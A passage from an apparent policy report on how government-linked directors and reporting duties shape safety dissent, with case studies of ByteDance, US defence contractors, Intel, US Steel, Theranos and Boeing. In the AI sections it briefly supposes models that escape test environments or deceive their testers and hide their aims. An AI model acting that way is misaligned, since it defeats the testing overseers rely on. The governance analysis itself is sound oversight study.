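| Cleared outside director at a foreign-owned defence contractor | The owner, with US government approval | The owner, after notifying the government | A signed undertaking to enforce a security agreement and report breaches |

### ByteDance's 1 per cent shareholder

A golden share is a small government shareholding that carries special rights, such as a veto or a board seat. ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, sold one on 30 April 2021. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021) names the three state bodies behind the buyer: a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet; the national broadcaster, China Media Group; and the Beijing city government's investment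 arm. Their 1 per cent stake came with one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board. The seat went to Wu Shugang, whom the South China Morning Post describes as a government official.

A 1 per cent holding would not normally be enough to elect a director. The price also suggests that the state was not making an ordinary investment. The buyer paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That values the whole subsidiary at roughly $31 million, a tiny sum for a company responsible for some of China's most popular apps.

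Wu's seat is on the board of ByteDance's Beijing unit, although it is often wrongly described as a seat on ByteDance's own board. The parent is a Cayman Islands holding company with its own directors. BNN Bloomberg (2021) notes that the state bought into the Beijing unit rather than the holding company, which includes TikTok and the other overseas businesses. ByteDance said in a statement carried by Euronews (2021) that the unit covers only part of its Chinese video and news business, along with several of the licences that business needs. Wu therefore has no vote on the parent's decisions, but he may have some leverage over them because the parent needs those licences to operate in China.

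How much a single director can do on a board of three depends on the company's articles. If a simple majority decides, the other two can outvote him. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the articles gave Wu a say over strategy, investment, mergers, the distribution of profits and the choice and pay of the top three executives. Sayari (2026), a company that sells data on corporate ownership, says golden shares in large Chinese technology companies can give the government control over content and major investments, and even an outright veto. This general description doesn't establish that Wu has a veto or has ever used one.

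The state has also bought stakes in units of other Chinese technology companies. In April 2020 it took a 1 per cent stake in a unit of Weibo, a social network, also with the right to appoint one of three directors. Sayari reports a similar purchase at an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. Osawa and Oster reported in *TikTok’s Owner ByteDance Quietly Changed Its China Unit’s Name* that ByteDance's unit has since changed its name. It is unclear whether Wu still holds the seat.

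There is no public evidence that Wu or any successor has approved, delayed or opposed an AI product. No ByteDance employee has publicly described holding back a safety concern because of the state's director. ByteDance makes Doubao, one of China's most widely used chatbots, but public descriptions of the Beijing unit concern video, news and licences, so the director may have no formal say over Doubao.

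Even if Doubao were unusually cautious, the board seat would be a poor explanation. Since August 2023, with or without a golden share, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to control what it produces, and many must pass a security assessment before launch. A better test would compare similar products at companies with and without a state director, or products inside and outside the Beijing unit.

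Who the shareholders are suggests which objections a state director would support. One of the three is a broadcaster, and another is a fund run by the agency that polices online content. Their appointee would probably support an engineer who warned that a model might produce politically sensitive answers. He would have less reason to take up a warning that a model deceives its users, and an engineer who objected in front of him to something the government had asked for would be taking a considerable risk.

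### How the Pentagon guards foreign-owned contractors

The US government has its own system for placing trusted directors on the boards of private companies. It applies to foreign-controlled contractors that do classified work, such as the American subsidiary of the British company BAE Systems. The rules are in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations), and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, enforces them for most contractors. The process has five main steps.

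1. **Disclosure.** The contractor reports its foreign ownership, debts and income. DCSA then decides whether the owner has the power to affect classified work, even if the owner has never used that power.
2. **Choice of agreement.** Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its votes to American proxy holders, who run the company almost as if they owned it. The owner keeps a say over a few fundamental matters, such as a sale, a merger or bankruptcy. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps its votes and a minority of the board seats, but outside directors must outnumber its representatives. In return for that influence, some contractors need extra government approval before they can see the most sensitive secrets.
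3. **Approval of directors.** The owner proposes the proxy holders or outside directors and DCSA approves them. They must be US citizens living in the country, hold a security clearance and have no earlier ties to the contractor or its owner.
4. **A government security committee.** These cleared directors, together with executives who hold clearances, form a permanent committee of the board. It oversees the contractor's security officer and controls visits, electronic communications and transfers of technology between the contractor and its parent. The owner's representatives may not join it.
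5. **Reporting.** Committee members sign a statement acknowledging that the government relies on them. They must make sure that DCSA learns of any breach of the agreement, or any attempt at one. The contractor also files a compliance report and meets the agency every year.

DCSA can enforce the agreement by invalidating the contractor's clearance, which stops it from winning new classified work. The standard special security agreement also protects the directors. An owner that wants to remove one must notify DCSA and, except in an emergency, have an approved successor ready. The contractor and its parent must cover an outside director's legal costs, unless the director was grossly negligent or deliberately did wrong.

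Many cleared outside directors are retired officers and officials, so they also have personal ties to government. But their power to report a breach doesn't depend on those ties. A former banker with a clearance would have the same duty to report and protection as a retired general.

### A written duty to report safety problems

No AI developer is known to have a director with an equivalent duty for safety. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. That duty falls on the company. If executives decide an event doesn't qualify, a director who disagrees has no separate legal duty to report it and may breach confidentiality by doing so.

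A written duty would help most in that situation. The director would no longer need a majority, because the agreement would already require that certain facts go to the agency. Reporting them would also look less like disloyalty. In the earlier worked example's terms, the duty would lower c, what the director stands to lose by objecting. It could also raise p, the chance that the objection changes the decision, since executives who know a report is coming have a reason to fix the problem first.

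A duty to report discourages candour. Engineers and executives speak more freely about problems they only half understand when nobody in the room has to pass them on. If a safety director must report, managers may hold the real discussion before the meeting, keep doubts out of writing or send the committee only finished conclusions. Staff who distrust the government might avoid the director. The duty would then reduce q, the chance that the director learns of the problem in time.

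In the earlier example, with q at 0.5 and p at 0.1, a willing director had a 5 per cent chance of changing the decision. If a reporting duty triples p to 0.3, that chance improves only if q stays above about 0.17. With q at 0.2 the chance is 6 per cent, but at 0.15 it is 4.5 per cent, slightly worse than with no duty. These figures are invented, but they show that a strong reporting duty can fail if it leads people to withhold information.

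**Example: two reporting clauses**

A clause might oblige a safety director to report "any serious concern about a model". That would cover almost every useful committee discussion, so executives would choose their words with the agency in mind. A narrower clause might oblige the director to report within three days if a model leaves its test environment, if the company releases a model that failed one of its own safety tests, or if anyone conceals a test result from the committee. Staff would then know in advance what the director had to pass on, and could discuss other doubts freely.

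The second clause is closer to the defence model, which mostly concerns recognisable events, such as an unauthorised visit or a transfer of controlled technology. Many AI risks are harder to define. Two competent researchers can disagree about whether a result shows that a model was deceiving its testers. A narrow duty would miss some of the most important disputes, so it could support a committee's judgement but not replace it.

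The defence system also works because DCSA and the cleared directors both want to keep secrets from the foreign owner. An AI safety director might have to report to a government that is buying the model or wants developers to move faster. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a department can regard a developer's safeguard as the problem. Reporting to a civilian agency with no contracts to award would be safer, particularly if a legislature or an outside auditor received a copy of the reports.

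### Intel: votes without a seat

A government can own shares in a company without having a director on its board. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, a 9.9 per cent stake, for about $8.9 billion. Intel had expected to receive most of that money as grants. It described the stake as passive, with no board representation and no governance or information rights.

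The shares do carry votes, however. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, says that the Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board does not recommend. The department may vote as it wishes on three subjects:

- action by Intel that would break the agreement
- attempts to end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government
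- measures that would seriously impair Intel's ability to keep its side of the agreement.

This arrangement strengthens whoever already controls the board. If the board opposes a candidate who would press a safety concern, and all stockholders vote, the candidate's supporters need more than 55 per cent of the shares that the government does not own. Intel warned that the agreement would reduce other stockholders' influence over the choice of directors.

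The second exception would matter more at an AI company. A stockholder proposal to stop military sales could seriously harm the company's relationship with the government, so the government would be free to vote against it even if the board supported it. Most decisions to refuse a contract never reach a stockholder vote, so the government would have to rely on other kinds of pressure. It could already apply such pressure before it owned any of Intel, as when President Trump publicly called for the resignation of the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, about two weeks before the deal.

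### US Steel: a seat and a veto

The US government received a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the government appoint and remove one independent director and block certain decisions (Holland & Knight, 2025). It has little value as an investment, and one lawyer told S&P Global that it would "just be the hook to get the director". According to the law firm Cravath, the government already demanded board rights and vetoes fairly often when reviewing foreign takeovers, but using a golden share to secure them was a marked departure.

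In November 2025, Trump (2025) appointed David Shapiro, a serving Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*. He gave the power to use the veto to William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department. Both appointments last only while the men work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that the charter gave the veto to Trump personally while he is president, after which it passes to federal agencies.

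Shapiro is a government employee, but he fills a seat that the agreement reserves for an "independent" director. Unlike Paul Christiano, who keeps his federal job separate from his seat at OpenAI by recusing himself at his agency, Shapiro is on US Steel's board because of his federal job. He has one vote on the board, which had seven members in July 2025, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025). But if he objects to something on the veto list, executives know that a colleague in his department can stop it.

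The list protects production and jobs. PublicSource reports that it covers cuts to Nippon Steel's promised investment, a change of name or headquarters, closing or idling plants, and moving production or jobs abroad. These rights have already changed one of the company's decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned that Trump would block it. Shapiro joined the board two months later, so the threat of a veto was enough without a director.

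An explosion at US Steel's Clairton coke plant killed two workers in August 2025, but nothing on the published list would let the government protect workers by ordering a dangerous plant to close. The veto could even hinder such a closure. Lutnick's summary of the terms exempts routine temporary stoppages for safety, but a director who wanted to close an old plant permanently because it was dangerous might need the president's consent.

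The same problem could arise at an AI developer. A government that wanted to stay ahead of China might ask for a veto over moving research abroad, closing data centres or suspending a major training run. The veto over suspending training would let it overrule a safety committee that had voted to pause. A veto over releasing models above a certain level of danger would have the opposite effect, and a worried director who lost a board vote could turn to the government for support. Both kinds of veto would be golden shares, and the government might appoint the same director under either.

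### Proposals for a public stake in AI companies

By June 2026, politicians and executives were discussing whether the government should own part of the AI companies too. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been talking to Sam Altman about the idea for more than a year. Only two of the proposals would clearly give the government board seats.

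| Proposal | Size of stake | Board rights for the public | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's idea, reported in July 2026 | 5 per cent of each leading developer | None reported | No developer has announced a transfer of shares to the government |
| Trump's remarks, June 2026 | Not specified | None specified | No detailed plan published |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50 per cent of each large AI company | As many directors as the shares can elect | Introduced in the Senate, with almost no chance of passing this Congress |
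| Abdul El-Sayed's campaign plan, June 2026 | Supports Sanders's 50 per cent | A majority of seats | A Senate candidate's proposal, not a bill |
| Anthropic's fund, October 2026 | 5 per cent, held by a company-owned fund | None | Announced, subject to stockholders' approval |

In April 2026, OpenAI first proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI produces. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested leading developers give 5 per cent of their equity to US sovereign funds. A stake that size would not let the government elect a director at OpenAI Group, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board.

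A 5 per cent government stake could still affect safety dissent. A long delay to an important model would lower the value of the government's shares, and perhaps the payments to households that depended on them. Officials who regulate the company would then have a new reason to hope that a safety objection was mistaken. But the added pressure might be slight, because the stake is small and the government already wants AI companies to grow and pay tax.

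Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted investment accounts for children to hold the shares, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The choice matters for governance because millions of small accounts would be much harder to coordinate than a single fund. The White House Accord of September gives the government no shares.

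Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants AI companies to give the public control as well as money. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says that Americans must be able to slow AI down. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax, payable in new shares, on companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government. A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and choose representatives for each company's board.

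Like cleared outside directors, those representatives would have a written duty. Theirs would be to advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill protects them from liability when they put these goals ahead of profit, and protects the whole board when it acts on the goals. A representative and any colleagues who agreed could therefore argue for delaying a model without fearing a stockholder lawsuit. But the bill doesn't rank the goals, so a representative who cared most about solvency or jobs could use the same protection to argue for a release.

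The bill would also require the commission to publish its stockholder votes every quarter and report each year on significant positions taken in the boardroom, leaving out confidential information that could affect share prices. The annual report provision needs redrafting because it covers commissioners who sit on company boards, which another clause forbids. If it applied to the representatives instead, it could give outsiders their first regular account of safety objections at AI companies.

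Read literally, the bill would give the government half of every class of Anthropic's stock, including the Class T stock that the Long-Term Benefit Trust uses to elect most of the directors. The trust could then no longer fill those seats without the agreement of the commission, whose members the president would nominate. A bill that Sanders presents as a way to slow AI down could therefore weaken the body that Anthropic created to protect its public purpose.

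American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that other directors might change their positions for fear of government retaliation. It also warns that representatives with the same goals could coordinate rival companies, even though the bill forbids this. The fear of retaliation could affect objections as well as approvals. If the administration wanted a model quickly, directors who disagreed would have to say so in front of people chosen by a government commission. Supporters can reply that Anthropic faced severe government pressure without any such directors, and that the bill limits any one party to four of the seven commissioners and lets the president remove commissioners only for cause.

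Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. El-Sayed, a Democrat who was running for the Senate in Michigan, went further in Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026). He proposed that the public appoint or elect a majority of directors at every frontier developer, and that these directors be permanently banned from working for a major technology company afterwards. The ban would remove one reason for directors to keep quiet, the hope of a later industry job, but it would also deter many people who understand the technology from serving.

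Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was the clearest opponent within the administration of government stakes in AI companies. Asked on 16 September whether the government should own them, he replied "I hope not", and added, "We don't want government to get in the middle", BOL News reported. He preferred to enforce existing laws when products fail, and suggested that companies could voluntarily pause some work while they studied the risks. His own department had already intervened in Anthropic's affairs without owning shares in the company.

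In October two companies announced share plans that do not involve the government. Anthropic said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund that it would own, and Elon Musk said that SpaceX would give stock to "every kid in America" in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). Anthropic has not said who will run the fund or whether it will vote its shares. If Anthropic's managers cast those votes, the fund will increase their influence, just as the government's shares increase the influence of Intel's board.

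## Theranos: former secretaries and generals on the board of a failing blood-testing company

Theranos, a private blood-testing company in California, put eight former senior officials on its board between 2011 and 2015. OpenAI and Anthropic together have three government-affiliated directors. No state body chose the Theranos directors or could instruct them, so any influence they had from their government careers came through reputation and contacts. Testimony and documents from the criminal trial after the company's collapse show what some of these directors heard and how they responded. No AI developer has disclosed as much detail about its own board.

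### What Theranos claimed

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19, and ran it as chief executive. She claimed that its own analyser, about the size of a desktop computer, could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In September 2013 the company began testing customers of the pharmacy chain Walgreens.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Holmes of fraud in March 2018. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018), Theranos' own analyser performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests on its menu. Staff ran another 50 to 60 on other manufacturers' machines, altered to take small samples. They did the rest with standard equipment or sent the blood to outside laboratories. Holmes also told investors that the Defense Department was using the device in Afghanistan and on medical helicopters. The SEC alleged that neither claim was true,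 and that Theranos had earned about $300,000 from three military contracts.

Holmes settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations. In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

### Who sat on the board

George Shultz joined the board in July 2011 after a two-hour meeting with Holmes. Over the next three years, he helped recruit almost all the other outside directors.

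| Director | Government career | Medical or laboratory background |
|---|---|---|
| George Shultz | Secretary of state | None |
| Henry Kissinger | Secretary of state | None |
| William Perry | Secretary of defence | None |
| Sam Nunn | Senator | None |
| Gary Roughead | Admiral | None |
| James Mattis | Marine general, head of US Central Command | None |
| Bill Frist | Senate majority leader | Heart-transplant surgeon |
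| William Foege | Director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Physician and epidemiologist |

The other outside directors included a former head of the bank Wells Fargo and the chairman of the construction company Bechtel. The board had some medical knowledge, but none of these directors was known for running a clinical laboratory.

Many of the former officials may have had little part in governing the company. Holmes told shareholders in November 2015 that she had divided the board that July. Mattis, Riley Bechtel and the lawyer David Boies joined her and the company's president, Sunny Balwani, on a governing board, while the other directors became "counselors". She said this formalised how Theranos had worked for years. If so, Shultz and Kissinger had acted more as advisers than as directors, although they had a director's full legal powers until the change.

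### David Shoemaker's question

Mattis was overseeing the war in Afghanistan when he met Holmes in San Francisco in 2011. He hoped a portable analyser would help save wounded soldiers. Szoldra (2018), in *Defense Secretary Mattis Has Some Questions To Answer*, reports that by June 2012 Mattis was telling Holmes his staff were "kicking this into overdrive".

Lieutenant Colonel David Shoemaker, a specialist in medical regulation, was reviewing Theranos's device for the military. Fierce Biotech's *Theranos asked military general for help tamping down 'misinformation' from the DOD* describes how he formally asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the company's plan to distribute its tests without FDA clearance. Shoemaker worked for a possible customer, not for Theranos, so his objection is not safety dissent in the strict sense. The episode still shows how a company can turn to a powerful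 supporter for help against a critic.

Holmes called the reviewer's information "blatantly false", according to BioPharma Dive, and in August 2012 she asked Mattis to help correct it with the regulators. Fortune (2016) reported that he forwarded her complaint to other military officials the same day. BioSpace's *Emails Reveal Theranos CEO Sought Marine General’s Help in Skirting Federal Inquiry* quotes him asking how to overcome "this new obstacle", but also saying he had tried to get the device tested "legally and ethically". He was impatient with the question but did not ask anyone to break the rules.

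That month Shoemaker went to Tampa to see Mattis. Discoveries in Health Policy (2018), a blog that draws on the journalist John Carreyrou's book about Theranos, says he took a senior FDA official, Alberto Gutierrez, with him. Shoemaker, a lieutenant colonel, was several ranks below Mattis, a four-star general, but Mattis had no authority over the FDA. Shoemaker later said that Mattis wanted a side-by-side comparison of Theranos' device and the military's existing tests.

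The military and Theranos planned a study at the hospital on Bagram Air Base in Afghanistan, using samples with the patients' identities removed. Theranos delayed its shipment while it retested devices built specially for the project, and the military never deployed them. Shoemaker's objection probably helped keep an uncleared device away from wounded soldiers, though the company's delays may have contributed as much. He was also right to ask about clearance, since the SEC alleged that FDA officials told Holmes in late 2013 and 2014 that her analyser and tests needed clearance or approval.

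In March 2013, before he retired from the Marines later that year, Mattis wrote to Holmes that he was a "strong believer" in what she had built and hoped to test it soon, according to The Hill's *Former Defense Secretary Mattis testifies in Theranos CEO trial*. He joined her board in July. He testified that the job paid $150,000 a year and came with 500,000 stock options, according to KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*. Theranos' military contracts were far too small to trigger the one-year ban on taking pay from a contractor.

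He therefore knew when he became a director that a military specialist had questioned the device's legal status and that the FDA was involved. It is unclear whether he told the rest of the board.

### What two junior employees told George Shultz

Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, had junior jobs in the Theranos laboratory. A laboratory checks its machines with samples of known values, and should not use a machine on patients if the machine fails this check. Cheung testified in 2021 that staff would delete up to two of six data points to get the result they wanted, according to BioSpace's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*.

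She took her concerns to Balwani. According to MassDevice, she testified that he questioned whether she was qualified to judge and told her to process patients' samples "without question" if she wanted to keep working there. Tyler Shultz emailed Holmes about the laboratory's practices. He and she then had dinner with his grandfather.

Cheung told George Shultz that the company's demonstrations were a facade. Visitors saw a technician put their blood into a Theranos machine, but employees then took the cartridge to a laboratory downstairs and ran the tests on modified machines from other manufacturers, according to KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*. Tyler disputed the company's claims about accuracy. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial* reported Cheung's testimony that George Shultz brushed off their concerns. Shultz had died earlier that year, so he could not give the jury his account.

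He could have investigated what Cheung said about the demonstrations without a scientific background. Theranos was a Delaware company, so any director could ask for its records or insist on following a sample from the finger prick to the result. There is no public sign that he did either.

Cheung left in April 2014 and spoke to a Wall Street Journal reporter the following year. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that in June 2015 a man waited in a car all day to hand her a letter from Boies. The letter accused her of stealing trade secrets. Boies had attended Theranos board meetings for years as the company's lawyer, and he became a director in July 2015. After that, anyone who raised a concern about the laboratory with the governing board would have had to do so in front of him.

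Both employees eventually went to regulators. Tyler Shultz complained to New York's health department under a false name. Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies clinical laboratories, and her letter prompted a surprise inspection, according to The Irish Times. In January 2016 CMS announced that problems at the company's laboratory in Newark, California, posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety", KQED reported. One problem affected a test doctors use to set doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

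Theranos sent CMS a list of corrections, which the agency found incomplete. BioSpace's *Federal Health Regulators Release Lightly Redacted Theranos Report with More Details* quotes the agency as saying the corrections showed "a lack of understanding" of laboratory rules. CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate that July. Kingshuk Das, the laboratory's new director, testified that he voided every test run in 2014 and 2015 on the company's own Edison devices. He told Holmes that the devices had not worked "from the very beginning". Dark Daily cites an estimate of 50,000 to 60,000 voided results.

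Theranos kept testing patients for the nearly two years between Cheung's departure and the CMS finding. A director who believed her could have shortened that period by contacting CMS, as she did.

### What the directors knew

| Subject | What Holmes told or showed people | What a director heard from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | The military reviewer was wrong | Mattis met Shoemaker and an FDA official in 2012, before he joined the board |
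| Demonstrations | Theranos' device was testing the visitor's blood | Cheung told George Shultz in person that it was not |
| Accuracy | Board presentations included data on the tests | Tyler Shultz disputed the claims to his grandfather |
| Other companies' machines | Theranos did not buy them, she told an investor | The Wall Street Journal reported on them in October 2015 |

Mattis testified that Holmes misled him. According to Dark Daily, he said that he and other directors were surprised to learn in 2015 that Theranos relied on competitors' machines. *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis invested $85,000 in Theranos* (O'Brien and Iyengar) describes how he came to doubt the company after investing his own money in it. Mattis has a reputation to protect, but his account is consistent with how Holmes treated investors.

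Deception is a weaker excuse for what the directors did next. In October 2015, a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted Boies acknowledging that Theranos did not yet use its own device for every test. About two weeks later, Mattis (2015) praised Holmes's rebuttal as "a strong package" in *For our shareholders*, an email exchange that became a trial exhibit. He promised to reread the newspaper articles for claims the company had not yet countered, and asked whether directors could distribute the rebuttal "to help calm the waters". He could have asked for an independent check of the tests instead.

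The two boards issued a joint statement of support at about the same time. William Perry may have been less satisfied. In the same exchange, Holmes mentions emails from him and then lists five ways to get the company's data to the public, but Perry's emails are not included.

Mattis remained a director for another year. In December 2016 he recused himself from a board meeting because he was about to be nominated as defence secretary, as he told Holmes (2016) in *Theranos Board Call Dec 2016*. He resigned that month because of the new government job, not over a disagreement about blood tests, so his departure gave patients no warning.

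### Prestige and the other explanations

Theranos benefited from borrowed prestige, the trust that outsiders place in a company because of what its directors did elsewhere. One writer thanked the company for helping to arrange a meeting with Kissinger and also asked for Mattis's contact details. The boards' joint statement mentioned that their members included "senior government officials", but this was not evidence that the blood tests worked.

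There is less evidence that the directors' prestige kept people inside the company quiet. Two junior employees still complained to a former secretary of state, though Tyler's family tie to him got them a hearing most staff could not have had. Other directors may have hesitated to contradict Shultz or Mattis, as the research on deference would predict, but no public minutes show this.

Theranos had also driven out a sceptical director before any of the statesmen joined its board, so Holmes evidently did not need former officials there to defeat dissent. Avie Tevanian, a former Apple executive with no government career, questioned the company's finances and technical progress, often alone. He left in late 2007 after legal threats that he considered retaliation.

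Elizabeth Holmes's voting control partly explains what happened later. In early 2014 she persuaded the board and shareholders to create shares with 100 votes each, which only she would receive. She owned just over half the company's stock. If she held 51 of every 100 shares, she had 5,100 of 5,149 votes, or about 99 per cent, and could replace any director who opposed her. But the directors had agreed to this arrangement, and they could still ask questions, resign publicly or call a regulator.

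The directors' lack of expertise made Elizabeth Holmes easier to believe. Mattis conceded at her trial that he knew very little about science and had no background in laboratory testing. A clinical chemist would have known to ask for records of quality-control failures and comparisons with another laboratory. However, Shultz's main failure was not technical, since Cheung had described a deception that anyone could understand.

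Personal loyalty fits George Shultz's response better. He had championed Holmes and recruited colleagues to her board, so accepting his grandson's account would also have meant admitting that he had misled them. Ma and Khanna's study of Chinese boards suggests that personal ties can matter without any government connection.

Deliberate deception probably explains most of the directors' early confidence. It also worked on people who had never had a government career and who had good reason to be careful. The SEC alleged that Holmes led Walgreens executives past rows of miniLabs, a newer device that Theranos never used on patients' samples in its clinical laboratory. A journalist wrote in Fortune (2015) that she had described Theranos's use of other companies' machines to him as a recent change. A board of retired bankers might have believed her just as readily. The directors' prestige probably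 did more to reassure people outside the company than to silence anyone inside it, although that reassurance made employees' warnings harder to believe.

### How far the comparison reaches AI companies

| Feature of Theranos | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials dominated the outside directors | No, there are two government-affiliated directors | No on the board, which has one, but three of the four trustees have government ties |
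| No outside director specialised in the product | No, the SSC includes Kolter and Christiano | Largely yes, neither member of the safety committee has a background in AI research |
| The founder could outvote everyone | No, the Foundation appoints the company's directors | Partly, the founders have most of the general votes, but the trust elects four of seven directors |
| Directors relied heavily on management's account of the product | Yes, though outsiders also test some models | Yes, though outsiders also test some models |
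| A regulator could revoke the licence to operate | No | No |

No court has found that OpenAI or Anthropic faked a safety test. The nearest parallel is Toner's complaint that Altman gave OpenAI's board inaccurate information about safety processes, but that is much less serious than Theranos's staged demonstrations.

Directors of an AI company also have a harder technical question to answer than the Theranos board did. That board could have had several hundred people give two samples each, sent one to Theranos and the other to an established laboratory, and compared the results. Scientists did something similar in a study published in March 2016, and found that Theranos reported values outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as other services. No established laboratory can give a reference answer on whether a model is hiding its aims, so an AI director has to rely more on the people who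 ran the tests and loses more by dismissing them.

Cheung succeeded because CMS could enter the laboratory and take away its certificate. An AI employee whose director dismisses a similar warning can use California's reporting channels, but no US agency certifies AI laboratories, so none can close one by withdrawing its certificate.

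## Boeing: a well-connected board and the 737 MAX

Unlike Theranos, Boeing had a century of experience, thousands of engineers and a regulator that had to certify each new aircraft. Former officials held a smaller share of its board seats. Two of its new 737 MAX airliners still crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders then sued the directors. The company documents those shareholders obtained give an unusually full account of what a well-connected board heard about safety.

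### The two crashes

The 737 MAX was a redesign of an older airliner, with larger engines that tended to tilt its nose upwards. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The software relied on a single external sensor, and the manuals for American pilots did not describe it. On 29 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly forced down the nose of a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. It did the same to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grounded the aircraft three days later, after every other major regulator had done so.

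### When directors are liable for not knowing

Most large Delaware companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but state law does not let them extend this protection to disloyalty or bad faith. The duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty, so a director who breaches it can be personally liable.

A Delaware judge, William Allen, set out the duty in 1996 in a case about Caremark, a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system that reports central risks to them, or if they have a system but knowingly ignore a serious warning, which lawyers call a red flag. In both cases, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Allen called this possibly the hardest claim to win in corporate law.

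Such claims became more credible in 2019 with Marchand v. Barnhill, a case about contaminated ice cream that caused three deaths. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, the manufacturer. The directors argued that the company had followed food-safety regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that, for the court, nominal compliance did not show that the board itself monitored food safety, a "mission critical" risk for an ice cream company.

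The safety of powerful models is arguably as central to OpenAI or Anthropic as product safety was to Blue Bell and Boeing. But those two companies sold products under detailed federal safety rules, and AI developers face far fewer, so shareholders would find it harder to show that AI directors had ignored a legal obligation.

### What the court said about Boeing's board

New York's state pension fund and a Colorado fund for police and firefighters sued on Boeing's behalf. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed their oversight claim against the directors to proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn, 2021). Boeing said it was disappointed that the case would go beyond "this preliminary stage" (Fortune, 2021). Zurn had to accept the funds' well-supported allegations as true at that stage, and the case settled before a trial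 could test them. But the funds had already obtained more than 44,000 company documents, so many of the allegations came from Boeing's own minutes and emails.

Until April 2019, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, although one of the five standing committees, "special programs", oversaw classified work. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but it never discussed the 737 MAX's safety between the start of development and the grounding. Three people who attended the August 2011 meeting where the board approved the aircraft said no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety.

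Management decided what safety information the directors received. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first emailed them about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened, and told them the aircraft was safe. He later blamed the crew. The board's first call about the crash, on the day after Thanksgiving, was optional. At its December meeting, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters. In February 2019 it decided to delay any investigation of its own, and the second crash happened two weeks later.

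Employees' complaints stopped even lower in the company. Boeing's main internal process for safety reports, the Safety Review Board, consisted of middle managers and had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a long-serving manager at the 737 factory wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He later told the head of the 737 programme that he had seen the military shut down operations over much less. The programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

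One of Boeing's directors, Edmund Giambastiani, had been the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces. He was well placed to understand that comparison, but his standing could not help because neither this complaint nor any similar one reached the board.

Zurn held that the funds had adequately alleged both kinds of breach and that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives and a claim over the board letting Muilenburg keep about $38.6 million in shares when he left.

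### Who the directors were

| Director | Government or military career | Time on Boeing's board |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Duberstein | White House chief of staff | 1997 to 2019; lead director 2005 to 2018 |
| William Daley | Commerce secretary | 2006 to 2011 |
| Edmund Giambastiani | Admiral, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | From 2009 |
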